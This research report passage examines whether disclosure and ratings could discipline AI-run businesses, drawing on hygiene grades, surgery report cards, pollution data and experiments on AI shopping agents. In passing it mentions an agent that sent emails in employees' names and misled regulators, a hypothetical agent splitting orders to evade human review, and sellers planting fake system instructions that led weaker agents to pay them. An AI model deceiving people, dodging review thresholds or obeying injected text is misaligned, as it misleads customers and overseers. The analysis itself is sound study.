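Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, find a similar pattern under different assumptions. In their model, a firm doesn't know what its audience prefers, and it dislikes risk. Uncertainty alone wouldn't stop unraveling, because the firms with the most to gain on average would still disclose first. Disclosure is riskiest for firms at either extreme, because an audience that likes such a firm values it very differently from one that dislikes it. These firms therefore stay silent, while firms in the middle disclose. In an earlier summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), Bond and Zeng compare this to a politician deciding whether to release old tax returns. Voters might want to see a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one, which would excuse the small amount of tax the politician is known to have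 paid.

If these models are right, a voluntary autonomy score would attract firms in the middle of the scale and miss the most autonomous ones, which are the main reason to have a score. But Sun proves that another outcome is always possible, in which every firm discloses because customers assume that a silent firm is as far from the middle as it could be.

The few autonomous businesses that exist fit the theory only partly. Andon Market advertised its AI ownership to shoppers, but Luna didn't volunteer to job applicants that it was an AI. Skyfall promotes full autonomy to founders but doesn't plan to name the businesses on its public dashboards. In both cases, the audience that heard about the autonomy was the one likely to welcome it. A public score would reach every audience. That is a good argument for having one, but it also gives firms a reason to resist it.

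Competition might encourage disclosure. Janssen and Teteryatnikova, in *Horizontal product differentiation*, find that full disclosure is always a possible outcome among competing firms, and generally the only one if they advertise their prices and can describe their rivals' products as well as their own. A café with a human manager could put up a sign about the AI-run one across the street, but it would have to know how that café makes its decisions, and outsiders mostly don't. Competition can also discourage disclosure. *Strategic Information Disclosure* describes markets in which better-informed customers become more sensitive to price, so firms withhold information to avoid a price war, even when disclosure is free.

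The most promising way around the problem is to disclose facts that customers agree about. People who disagree about AI managers can still agree that a shop should reverse a wrong charge quickly, and that a reviewer who misses nine out of ten planted errors is a bad one. Unraveling is more likely with facts like these. In an extension of Celik's model, sellers fully reveal quality even while they stay vague about the attribute on which tastes differ. But a firm must be able to disclose the two separately. When sellers in Sun's model must disclose everything or nothing, even one of the highest quality may disclose nothing. This favors a profile with separate lines over a single score. However, according to Sun, sellers are more willing to join a survey that gives one overall grade than one that reports several measures, so a voluntary profile might attract fewer firms.

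Celik finds that compulsory disclosure generally reduces the combined welfare of buyers and sellers, and Sun finds that it can leave both sides worse off. In the example with 100 customers, it would cut the firm's revenue from $5,000 to $2,500, but customers would gain. When the firm stays silent, they pay exactly what they expect the service to be worth, so on average they gain nothing. With disclosure, the 50 who buy value the service at $75 on average and pay $50, for a total gain of $1,250. Neither model counts harm to anyone outside the sale, such as the city regulators whom Mona misled, so both are weak evidence against a rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

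### When honesty pays

In all of these models, the firm can withhold information but can't lie. That assumption may be reasonable for a count of apples, but not for a promise that a person will still be reviewing payments next year. Nobody can check in advance that such a promise will be kept, so the firm needs a reason to keep it.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, found that future profit can give sellers a reason to keep quality high. As Rasmusen (1989) summarizes it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high when they expect future prices to exceed marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, because they then have profit to lose. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats this extra profit as the return on an investment.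 A new firm has to sell good products at low prices until customers trust their quality, and it recovers that investment by charging higher prices later.

Suppose a firm earns a margin of $2,000 a month from customers who trust it, and discounts future money at 1% a month. If that income continued forever, it would be worth $200,000 today (2,000 ÷ 0.01). The firm could make a one-off $50,000 by taking payment for orders it doesn't intend to fill. If cheating would lose it all its future business, it would give up $200,000 to gain $50,000, so it would be better off staying honest.

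Usually some customers never find out, and some who do find out stay. Honesty then pays if

chance of discovery × share of business lost × value of future profit > gain from cheating.

With these figures, cheating is unprofitable only if the chance of discovery times the share of business lost exceeds 25%. If only half of the business would leave, the firm stays honest only if it thinks discovery is more likely than not. Published information could do the most good by raising the chance of discovery. Suppose everyone who learned of the cheating would leave, and an inspection scheme raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 30%. The expected loss would rise from $20,000 to $60,000, and cheating would no longer pay.

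The $200,000 also depends on the firm lasting forever. If the firm had a 5% chance of closing each month for unrelated reasons, the same stream of profit would be worth about $31,700, and cheating would be profitable even if discovery were certain. A firm that knows it will close in three years starts with about $60,200 of future profit to protect, and this amount falls below $50,000 once 28 months remain. An owner who can reopen under a new name has even less to lose.

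Andon Market had made no profit by mid-August, so on this theory it had little reason of its own to be honest unless it expected profits later. But its owner, Andon Labs, has a reputation to protect. Akerlof observed that brand names reassure buyers in a similar way, since disappointed customers can stop buying anything that carries the name. An independent shop with the same finances would lack that restraint. Profitable firms could also lose their incentive to be honest if agents make shops so cheap to run that price competition eliminates profits. Customers would get lower prices, but the shops would have no future profits to protect.

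The condition also assumes that the decision-maker considers future consequences. An owner may do that, but the emails Mona sent in two employees' names brought the café no obvious gain and look more like an error than a calculated fraud. The threat of lost profit can reduce such errors only indirectly, by giving the owner a reason to pay for better controls.

### From noticing to changing

Outsiders can see a problem and still have no effect on it. *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2002) distinguishes monitoring from influence. Investors monitor a bank if they assess its condition accurately and the prices of its stocks and bonds reflect their view. They influence it if its managers change course in response. Bliss and Flannery looked for influence and did not find strong evidence of it. Influence is hard to detect, though, because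 the fear of a falling price may stop a bad decision before anyone sees it.

In an autonomous business, there are more steps between a poor rating and a remedy. Suppose a café loses a fifth of its customers after a poor rating. The agent in charge may see only the sales figures and respond by cutting the price of cinnamon buns. Somebody has to tell the agent or the owner why the customers left. Even then, the remedy may be to hand some decisions back to people, which is normally the owner's decision.

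In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) call the path from published facts to changed conduct an "action cycle". After people understand the information and act on it, the firm has to notice that their choices have changed, work out why, and find it worthwhile to respond. They stress that information works best when it becomes part of people's existing routines and reaches them when and where they make a decision. A line on the café's price board would do this, but a dashboard on the owner's website would not. A firm may also respond by improving the figure without improving the conduct behind it, for example by hiring someone simply to click "approve".

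### What the evidence would have to show

A law could oblige firms to disclose. Without one, they will disclose widely only if:

- proving a claim costs a firm less than it gains from making it;
- outsiders know that the firm has the facts;
- outsiders pay a silent firm less than they pay a firm with an average result.

For disclosure to improve conduct, whether or not a law requires it:

- inspectors working separately must reach the same answer from the same records;
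- most of the audience must agree on which results are better;
- people must see the information when they choose, and enough of them must leave or pay less;
- the profit that a firm expects to lose by cheating must exceed what it would gain;
- someone with the power to change the firm must learn why customers left.

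## What have ratings and disclosure achieved in other industries?

Nobody has yet measured what happens when firms publish how autonomous they are. The closest evidence comes from restaurants, hospitals, factories and investment funds. Researchers have studied whether disclosure changed people's choices, whether it changed what firms did, and whether harm fell. Evidence of one outcome does not establish the others. For example, diners may avoid restaurants with a C hygiene grade without any fall in food poisoning.

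### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades, and inspectors began handing out grade cards in January 1998. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the score itself. The county had already inspected restaurants for years, so the cards mainly let customers see the results in the window.

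Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection and tax records from 13,544 restaurants and found that customers responded to the cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change detectably when its hygiene improved or got worse. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Average sales were about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more than a B.

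Average inspection scores also rose from about 75 to 90 between 1996 and 1998, but Jin and Leslie attribute about ten of those fifteen points to two changes in the scoring rules. They credit compulsory grade cards with 4.4 points, an increase of 5.3%.

Cleaner kitchens may not explain all of even that increase. After the cards arrived, a suspiciously large number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking occasional violations to spare restaurants a B, so they turned to hospital records. In 1998, admissions for digestive illnesses that people usually catch from food fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model, they estimated that compulsory grades reduced these admissions by 20%.

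### The dispute over illness

The 20% figure became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. *Full Disclosure*, a book by Fung, Graham and Weil, relied on the Los Angeles evidence to present restaurant grades as a model for other fields. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grades after the Los Angeles study came out. In 61% of the policy debates they identified, somebody cited the illness result in support of grading.

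Ho and colleagues had planned a trial in Seattle to build on that result. When they collected hospital records going back to 1983, they found that a salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the grades. The main source appeared to be contamination at one large egg ranch. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the first grade cards went up. The original data began in 1995, so they missed the peak. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state could make the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

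Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak and no restaurant grades. Its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the Southern California counties outside Los Angeles, treating those counties as if they had introduced grades that year. None had changed its grading policy, but the estimated "effect" was about the same as in Los Angeles.

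The model also assumed that food-related illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling while the other was rising. In the reanalysis, correcting this mistake alone reduced the estimated effect of compulsory grades from about 27% to 18% when Los Angeles was compared with the rest of California. The effect disappeared when Los Angeles was compared with the rest of Southern California.

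In a reply with the same main title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and Northern California. They agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, but suggested that the grades might have made restaurants safer across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles, and inspectors needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly. Instead, illness fell by similar amounts across the region, and the decline began years before the grades.

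The outbreak is the better explanation because it accounts for both the timing and the geography, and a regional benefit from the grades accounts for neither. Ho and colleagues did not reexamine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so those still stand.

The grades may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, so a 20% reduction would be about 43 fewer admissions, and a single outbreak from contaminated eggs could hide it. In an earlier version of their reanalysis, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reported that sounder methods lacked the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect.

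New York City introduced letter grades for restaurants in 2010, and the evidence there has a similar weakness. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that salmonella infections then fell by 5.3% a year in the city relative to the rest of the state. But in a separate comparison, infections fell by 8.8% a year in the city and by 7.5% in the surrounding counties, which were not part of the program. Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters from those counties benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city, but something else may have reduced infections across the whole area. The city also changed its inspections, fines and training at the same time, so we can't attribute even the difference between the city and those counties entirely to the grades.

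### Where people see the rating

For a while, some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants decide whether to display their cards. Scores there rose by 3.9%, almost as much as where display was compulsory, but the owners may have expected it to become compulsory for them too. Revenue responded less. Restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suspect that customers who saw no card assumed that the inspector had not yet come. If so, they thought too well of restaurants that withheld their grades, a mistake that players in the laboratory games also made.

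A public score can also have little effect because people don't see it when they choose. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco's hygiene scores on Yelp, a website where customers review local businesses. Posting the scores there reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A special alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests some of them improved their hygiene.

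Yelp's star ratings also affect sales. Michael Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) matched Seattle restaurants' ratings with their revenue. Yelp rounds a restaurant's average to the nearest half star, so two restaurants with almost identical reviews can display different ratings. Luca used these cases to separate the effect of the stars from the effect of good food. An extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. Only independent restaurants saw this effect, presumably because diners already knew what to expect from chains. Luca measured how customers responded, so the result does not show that restaurants improved their cooking.

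Reputation alone does not seem to be enough to ensure restaurant hygiene, since diners usually can't judge how clean a kitchen is. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that restaurants had stronger incentives to stay clean if they belonged to a chain or had more repeat customers. Franchised branches, however, tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. Posting grades still improved hygiene significantly.

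### How surgeons improved their numbers

Surgeons can improve their ratings in a way restaurants can't, because they have some choice over whom they operate on. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so that surgeons who took the hardest cases wouldn't look incompetent. But surgeons know more about their patients than the state's data include. They can lower their published death rates without operating any better by turning away patients who are frailer than their records suggest.

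New York's reports on coronary bypass surgery contained useful information. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. But few patients seem to have used the reports, since a provider's performance was not associated with later changes in market share. In a 1996 survey described in *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral* (2013), New York's cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, also said the reports had little effect on their recommendations. Some earlier research, however, did find that highly rated surgeons and hospitals gained market share.

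Even so, surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report, according to the 2006 article. Lost business is an unlikely reason if patients were not leaving them. Hospitals may have pushed them out, or they may have been embarrassed. Publicity can therefore change conduct without market discipline.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) cites a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. To measure the effect on patients, the paper studied older Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Report cards could hardly affect who was in this group, even if they changed who got an operation.

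The measure of sickness was the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this cost fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and stayed flat among those in other states. Among heart attack patients in general, it rose by 8% to 9% in both groups of states. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were therefore operating on healthier people, although the people who might need surgery were not getting healthier.

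Dranove and colleagues estimate that the report cards raised a heart attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. Healthier patients accounted for the whole increase, and the extra operations brought them no measurable benefit. Among sicker patients, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and the rate of repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points from a base of 5.5%. The evidence on deaths among sicker patients was weaker, because deaths rose significantly under only one of two assumptions about when New York's reports took effect.

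Earlier studies looked only at people who had bypass surgery and concluded that the report cards saved lives. Dranove and colleagues found the same thing when they looked only at those patients, whose death rate in the following year fell by about one percentage point. But care got worse for the people who needed it most, even though the published figure improved.

The report cards did some good. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues note that the long-run effects could be positive if weak surgeons leave and others improve. The departures in New York are a sign that weak surgeons do leave. Dranove and colleagues also suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness, not just those who have an operation, so that surgeons cannot improve their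 figures by turning people away.

### Polluters and investment funds

The Toxics Release Inventory is a US database in which factories must report how much of certain chemicals they release. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industry.

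This evidence comes close to showing that publication changed conduct, but the factories supplied the figures themselves, often as estimates. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared those figures with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, the monitors did not show drops as large as the factories had reported. The headline total also adds up pounds of chemicals that differ greatly in harmfulness, so a factory can cut its total substantially by releasing less of something fairly harmless. An autonomy score has the same flaw if it gives equal weight to refunding a customer and firing an employee.

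Investors can respond strongly to a simple sustainability rating. In March 2016 the research firm Morningstar began rating funds from one to five globes, based on how well the companies they held managed environmental and social risks. Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, estimated that the lowest rating led investors to withdraw more than $12 billion and that the highest attracted more than $24 billion. Investors reacted mainly to the number of globes and paid little attention to the detailed scores behind it.

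The funds changed less. *Sustainability or Performance?* (Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, 2024) reports that some managers bought shares in better-rated companies to earn more globes, but those purchases hurt returns and the practice faded. It is unclear whether anyone outside the funds benefited. When a fund sells its shares in a coal company, somebody else buys them, and the company can burn as much coal as before. An autonomous business could similarly improve its score without changing how decisions are made. A café could hire an outside firm to order its bread and report that agents no longer make that decision, even if the outside firm uses an agent.

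### The three outcomes side by side

| Scheme | Did people choose differently? | Did firms change? | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Yes; an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B | Scores rose, partly because inspectors were lenient | Unproven |
| Surgery report cards | Mixed evidence | Yes; some surgeons left and others chose healthier patients | It rose for sicker patients in the first years |
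| Yelp stars | Yes; 5% to 9% more revenue per star | Not measured | Not measured |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Investors did | Reported emissions fell | Uncertain; monitors did not confirm all the cuts |
| Fund globes | Yes; billions of dollars moved | Some did for a time | No clear evidence |

The evidence is strongest that ratings and disclosure change people's choices, and weakest that they reduce harm. One reason is that sales and fund flows are easier to measure than illness or pollution. But the surgery reports show that the difference can be more than a measurement problem, because firms respond to the published number and may find an easier way to improve it than reducing harm.

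### What would carry over to an autonomy score

The hygiene grades, the stars and the globes are all simple, and a score for an autonomous business could easily be as simple, whether it appeared on a café door or a checkout page. But businesses would aim for the cutoff, just as restaurants had no reason to aim for 95 when 90 earned the same A. If a person had to review every payment above $500, for example, an agent could split a $900 order into two of $450. Inspectors would need to look for patterns like this. In Los Angeles, a cluster of scores at exactly 90 revealed the lenient grading.

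Customers don't agree about AI managers the way diners agree that salmonella is bad. In this respect, facts about supervision, such as how often reviewers catch planted errors, are much more like hygiene grades. Publishing even these facts could backfire if a business can choose which cases count. An online shop that has to publish the share of orders its agents get wrong could start refusing complicated orders, as surgeons refused frail patients. Requiring the shop to count every request it receives, including those it turns down, would solve this problem, and Dranove and colleagues propose the equivalent remedy for hospitals.

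Repeat purchases would do more to discipline some autonomous businesses than others. A café regular passes the posted grade every morning and can go elsewhere as soon as it drops, but a job applicant deals with a firm once and may never see its grade. Luca's finding about chains suggests that a score would matter most for a new business without a familiar brand, and many autonomous businesses will probably start that way.

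Independent inspection would be the hardest feature to reproduce. Los Angeles could introduce grades within weeks because its inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year. They worked from a list of violations with fixed penalties, such as five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. They could also close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row, so compliance never depended on the grades alone. An autonomy score would start without inspectors, a list of violations or the power to close a firm. If firms reported on themselves instead, the score would resemble the Toxics Release Inventory more than a hygiene grade, and someone would still have to build an equivalent of the air monitors to check their reports. Bank records could provide that check for payments, since they show what an agent spent whether or not the firm reported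 it.

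## Would customers choose differently if they saw the score?

Researchers do not appear to have tested an autonomy score on customers, but they have told people that AI had served them or done some of the work, then measured sales or trust. Most of these studies concern a single chatbot or a person using ChatGPT, so applying their results to a whole firm takes some guesswork.

### When the caller admits to being a machine

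In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a real sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that did not disclose that it was one sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. On those figures, a disclosed chatbot sold slightly less than an inexperienced human (about 20% of the proficient workers' rate, against 25%), although its abilities had not changed. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, kept the calls shorter and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

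Late disclosure reduced the effect, but it is a poor remedy because it protects sales by withholding the fact while customers decide. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less. The experiment predates ChatGPT and used sales calls, which few people welcome from anyone, so its 79.7% figure is a poor forecast for a café in 2026.

More recent experiments found smaller drops, but they measured trust, and people can trust a firm less and still buy from it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure was worded more gently,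 for example by adding that a human had reviewed the AI's output. This suggests that a firm may struggle to win customers over by publishing how well it supervises its agents.

The penalty can appear even when the work is identical. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Some participants saw that ChatGPT had drafted the notice, while the rest saw only a loading wheel. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a moderate difference (d = 0.46, p = 0.03). The sample was small, but a replication found the same pattern. Participants who knew about ChatGPT saw the director's methods as less typical, and therefore saw the director as less committed and less authentic.

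The earlier experiments found a drop in trust even among people who used AI often, so the drop may not be due to AI use being unusual, and it may not shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. In an article for the University of Arizona, the two researchers say it is unclear whether it will fade. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, that little is known about how the level of detail in a disclosure affects trust. It is therefore also unclear whether a firm should use a one-line notice or a six-line profile.

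### Why an honest firm might stay quiet

If disclosure reduces sales regardless of service quality, it punishes honest firms. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 calls and, without disclosure, sells to 100 people at a profit of $50 each, or $5,000 in total. If disclosure cuts sales by 80%, the total falls to $1,000. Proficient human callers would still bring in $5,000 before wages, so the owner would earn more by hiring them if they cost less than $4,000 extra. Disclosure would then penalize firms for using AI rather than for bad service, even though the result would look like market discipline.

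The theory of unraveling depends on customers being suspicious of a silent firm. An autonomous business's silence may instead reassure them, because most people presumably assume that a shop has a human manager. A careful autonomous business then has as much reason to keep quiet as a reckless one. Luna's silence toward job applicants is consistent with this.

The risk of exposure, however, gives firms a reason to admit using AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else reveals the AI use than when the user admits it. Ober's article doesn't give the size of the difference, so suppose that a firm loses 18% of its customers' trust by admitting it and 30% by being exposed. Concealment then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60% (18 ÷ 30). A public register of autonomous businesses could raise the chance well above that, which would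 make admission the better choice.

A register would do less harm to good firms if it covered staffed businesses too. Suppose an AI-run shop reverses a wrong charge in one day and the staffed shop next door takes nine days. Customers who see only a "run by AI" label would go next door, but a list of both shops' refund times would give them a reason to stay.

### Customers who might prefer a machine

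Trust can drop on average without every customer objecting. If 80% of a neighborhood would avoid an AI-run café but the other 20% would choose it for lower prices or longer hours, that 20% may be all the customers it needs, and disclosure would help them find it.

There is less evidence for such a preference than for the penalty. Luo and colleagues' undisclosed chatbot shows that automated service can sell well, but not that people wanted it. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which sellers' AI shopping assistants raised sales and reduced returns. Fewer returns suggest that customers got what they wanted, which is a better sign than sales alone. But using an assistant to find shoes is different from choosing a shop because it has no human manager. A direct test would offer the same goods from a staffed shop and an AI-run one, label both truthfully, and vary the price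 gap until half the customers chose each. That would show how large a discount people demand for dealing with an AI manager, or how much extra some would pay.

### The case against mandatory disclosure

All these experiments made sure people noticed the disclosure, which a real notice cannot do. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider base their case against disclosure laws on this problem. For such a law to work, legislators have to choose the right facts, firms have to present them clearly, and people have to notice, read, understand and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that this rarely happens. A single disclosure is often too long to read, and people face so many that ignoring most of them is sensible. Legislators keep adding more because a disclosure rule looks like action and costs the government little. Ben-Shahar and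 Schneider don't think shorter forms solve the problem either, because leaving out facts doesn't make a complicated choice simpler.

Customers could easily ignore a notice about AI. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust*, 84% of a panel of AI experts agreed that companies should have to disclose AI use in their products. But Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW, who neither agreed nor disagreed, expected few people to read such notices, as with privacy statements. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai, who disagreed, warned of "notification fatigue" that would weaken more important warnings. As more firms use AI, a label that discloses only its use will also become less useful for telling firms apart.

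If a profile is too long for customers to read, someone else could read it for them. The Los Angeles hygiene grades changed restaurants' revenue even though diners saw only a letter based on an inspector's work. A single grade handles the problem of length well, but it can't suit customers who disagree about AI managers. An intermediary that knows its client could read the full profile and pick out what matters to that person. Comparison sites already do some of this, and AI shopping agents could in principle do it for every purchase.

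### Do shopping agents care about ratings?

A machine customer is an AI agent that chooses and buys on behalf of a person or firm. In experiments, such agents respond to ratings much more strongly than people do. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products in an online shop. For 14 of the models, the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by roughly 34 to 81 percentage points. For 30 people given the same pairs, the estimated effect was 5 points and not statistically significant.

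The agents seemed to care more about which product had the higher rating than about the size of the gap. If they treated an autonomy score the same way, they might choose a firm scoring 61 over one scoring 60 almost as often as over one scoring 30. Firms would then compete over one-point differences that the measurement is too crude to detect reliably.

Instructions had an even stronger effect. When told that the user valued expert recommendations, the agents followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. When told that the user distrusted experts, the agents gave recommendations almost no weight. A customer could therefore probably tell an agent to buy only from shops where a person reviews refunds, and another customer could ask for the opposite. This would solve the problem of divided tastes, but the agent might apply the instruction so rigidly that it paid far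 too much. A good instruction would include a limit, such as "unless it costs over 5% more".

Agents also favor products with badges. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shopping site with eight products per page and assigned prices, positions and badges at random. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised the chance to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller with the badge could have charged 65% to 138% more without losing sales. Because the badges were random, they carried no information about quality, but the agents had no way to detect this. An official autonomy grade might influence agents just as much, whether or not it was reliable.

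### Position, wording and speed

Shopping agents are also sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. In the mock shop, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, up from 4.5%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. A seller's own AI could also rewrite a product description to attract the agents. In three-quarters of cases this had no significant effect, but in one it raised a mousepad's market share with GPT-4.1 by 21.8 percentage points.

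In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase a single sentence can offset. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the increases that three sentences offset for headphones.

| Model | "Recommended by audio experts" | Best-seller claim with 10,000 customers | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" |
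|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.4% | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.6% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.0% | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% |

A low figure doesn't always mean that the sentence had no effect on the model. Claude Sonnet usually chose the expert-recommended headphones when prices were equal, but it was so sensitive to price that a small increase made it switch. The tests used only six pairs of headphones, so the percentages are rough.

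The last column shows that GPT-4o would pay 22% more for a product with a positively worded description than for a competing product with the sentence "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", even though both state the same fact. "Agents make 97% of decisions" and "People make 3% of decisions" might also get different responses, so a rater would have to fix the wording and not let each firm choose its own.

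How quickly a business replies could matter more than any score. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents message businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The customers' agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. A fully autonomous restaurant can reply in a second, while one where a person checks each offer may need ten minutes. With buyers like these, a firm that used human review would lose orders even if every customer said they wanted it.

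Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see, and longer lists led to worse purchases. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The overload that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe can therefore affect AI agents as well as people, although it may be easier to fix in software.

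All of these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and the biases may have shrunk, but some clearly last across generations. Allouah and colleagues report that agents have got better at simple tasks with an obvious best choice but still show strong position biases. The team's poster, which features GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, lists the same pattern. They also found that a model update can drastically change which products sell, so a firm's sales could collapse even if its conduct and score stayed the same.

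### Fake credentials and borrowed agents

If a rating sways customers, businesses have a reason to fake it. Bansal and colleagues let simulated restaurants add false claims to their descriptions, including an "A+ Rating" from the health department. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every kind of manipulation they tried, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the false credentials. Smaller models such as GPT-OSS-20B more often paid the restaurants that made false claims. Some restaurants also planted text, disguised as a system instruction, telling agents to choose them, and the weaker models often sent those restaurants every payment.

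An agent that ignores every credential on a seller's page won't be fooled by fake ones, but it will also miss the true ones. Agents would need to get the score from the rater's own database, where the seller can't edit it. A fake grade on the seller's page would then be useless, and an honest firm wouldn't have to persuade the agent that its grade was real.

The agent must also work for the customer. MIT IDE's *AI agents want to shop for you* distinguishes a "bring-your-own" agent from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform or retailer builds and lends to shoppers. The owner of a borrowed agent has a reason to design it to benefit the seller. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) had people choose an eBook using either an AI assistant or a search page. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026),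 the two experiments had 2,012 participants, and an assistant that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored books got many more people to pick them than search placement did. It is unclear whether this hurt anyone, since the participants were not significantly less willing to keep their book when offered $1 instead. But an agent that can steer people toward a sponsored book could also lead them to overlook an autonomy score that is inconvenient for the seller.

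### Would machine customers make the score work?

An autonomy score would probably affect sales more if the customers were machines. They can compare profiles for twenty shops before a person has finished reading one, and they follow their users' stated preferences closely. They would also make the score more tempting to exploit, because a small advantage can win so many orders. When millions of customers use the same few models, a trick that works on one agent works on much of the market.

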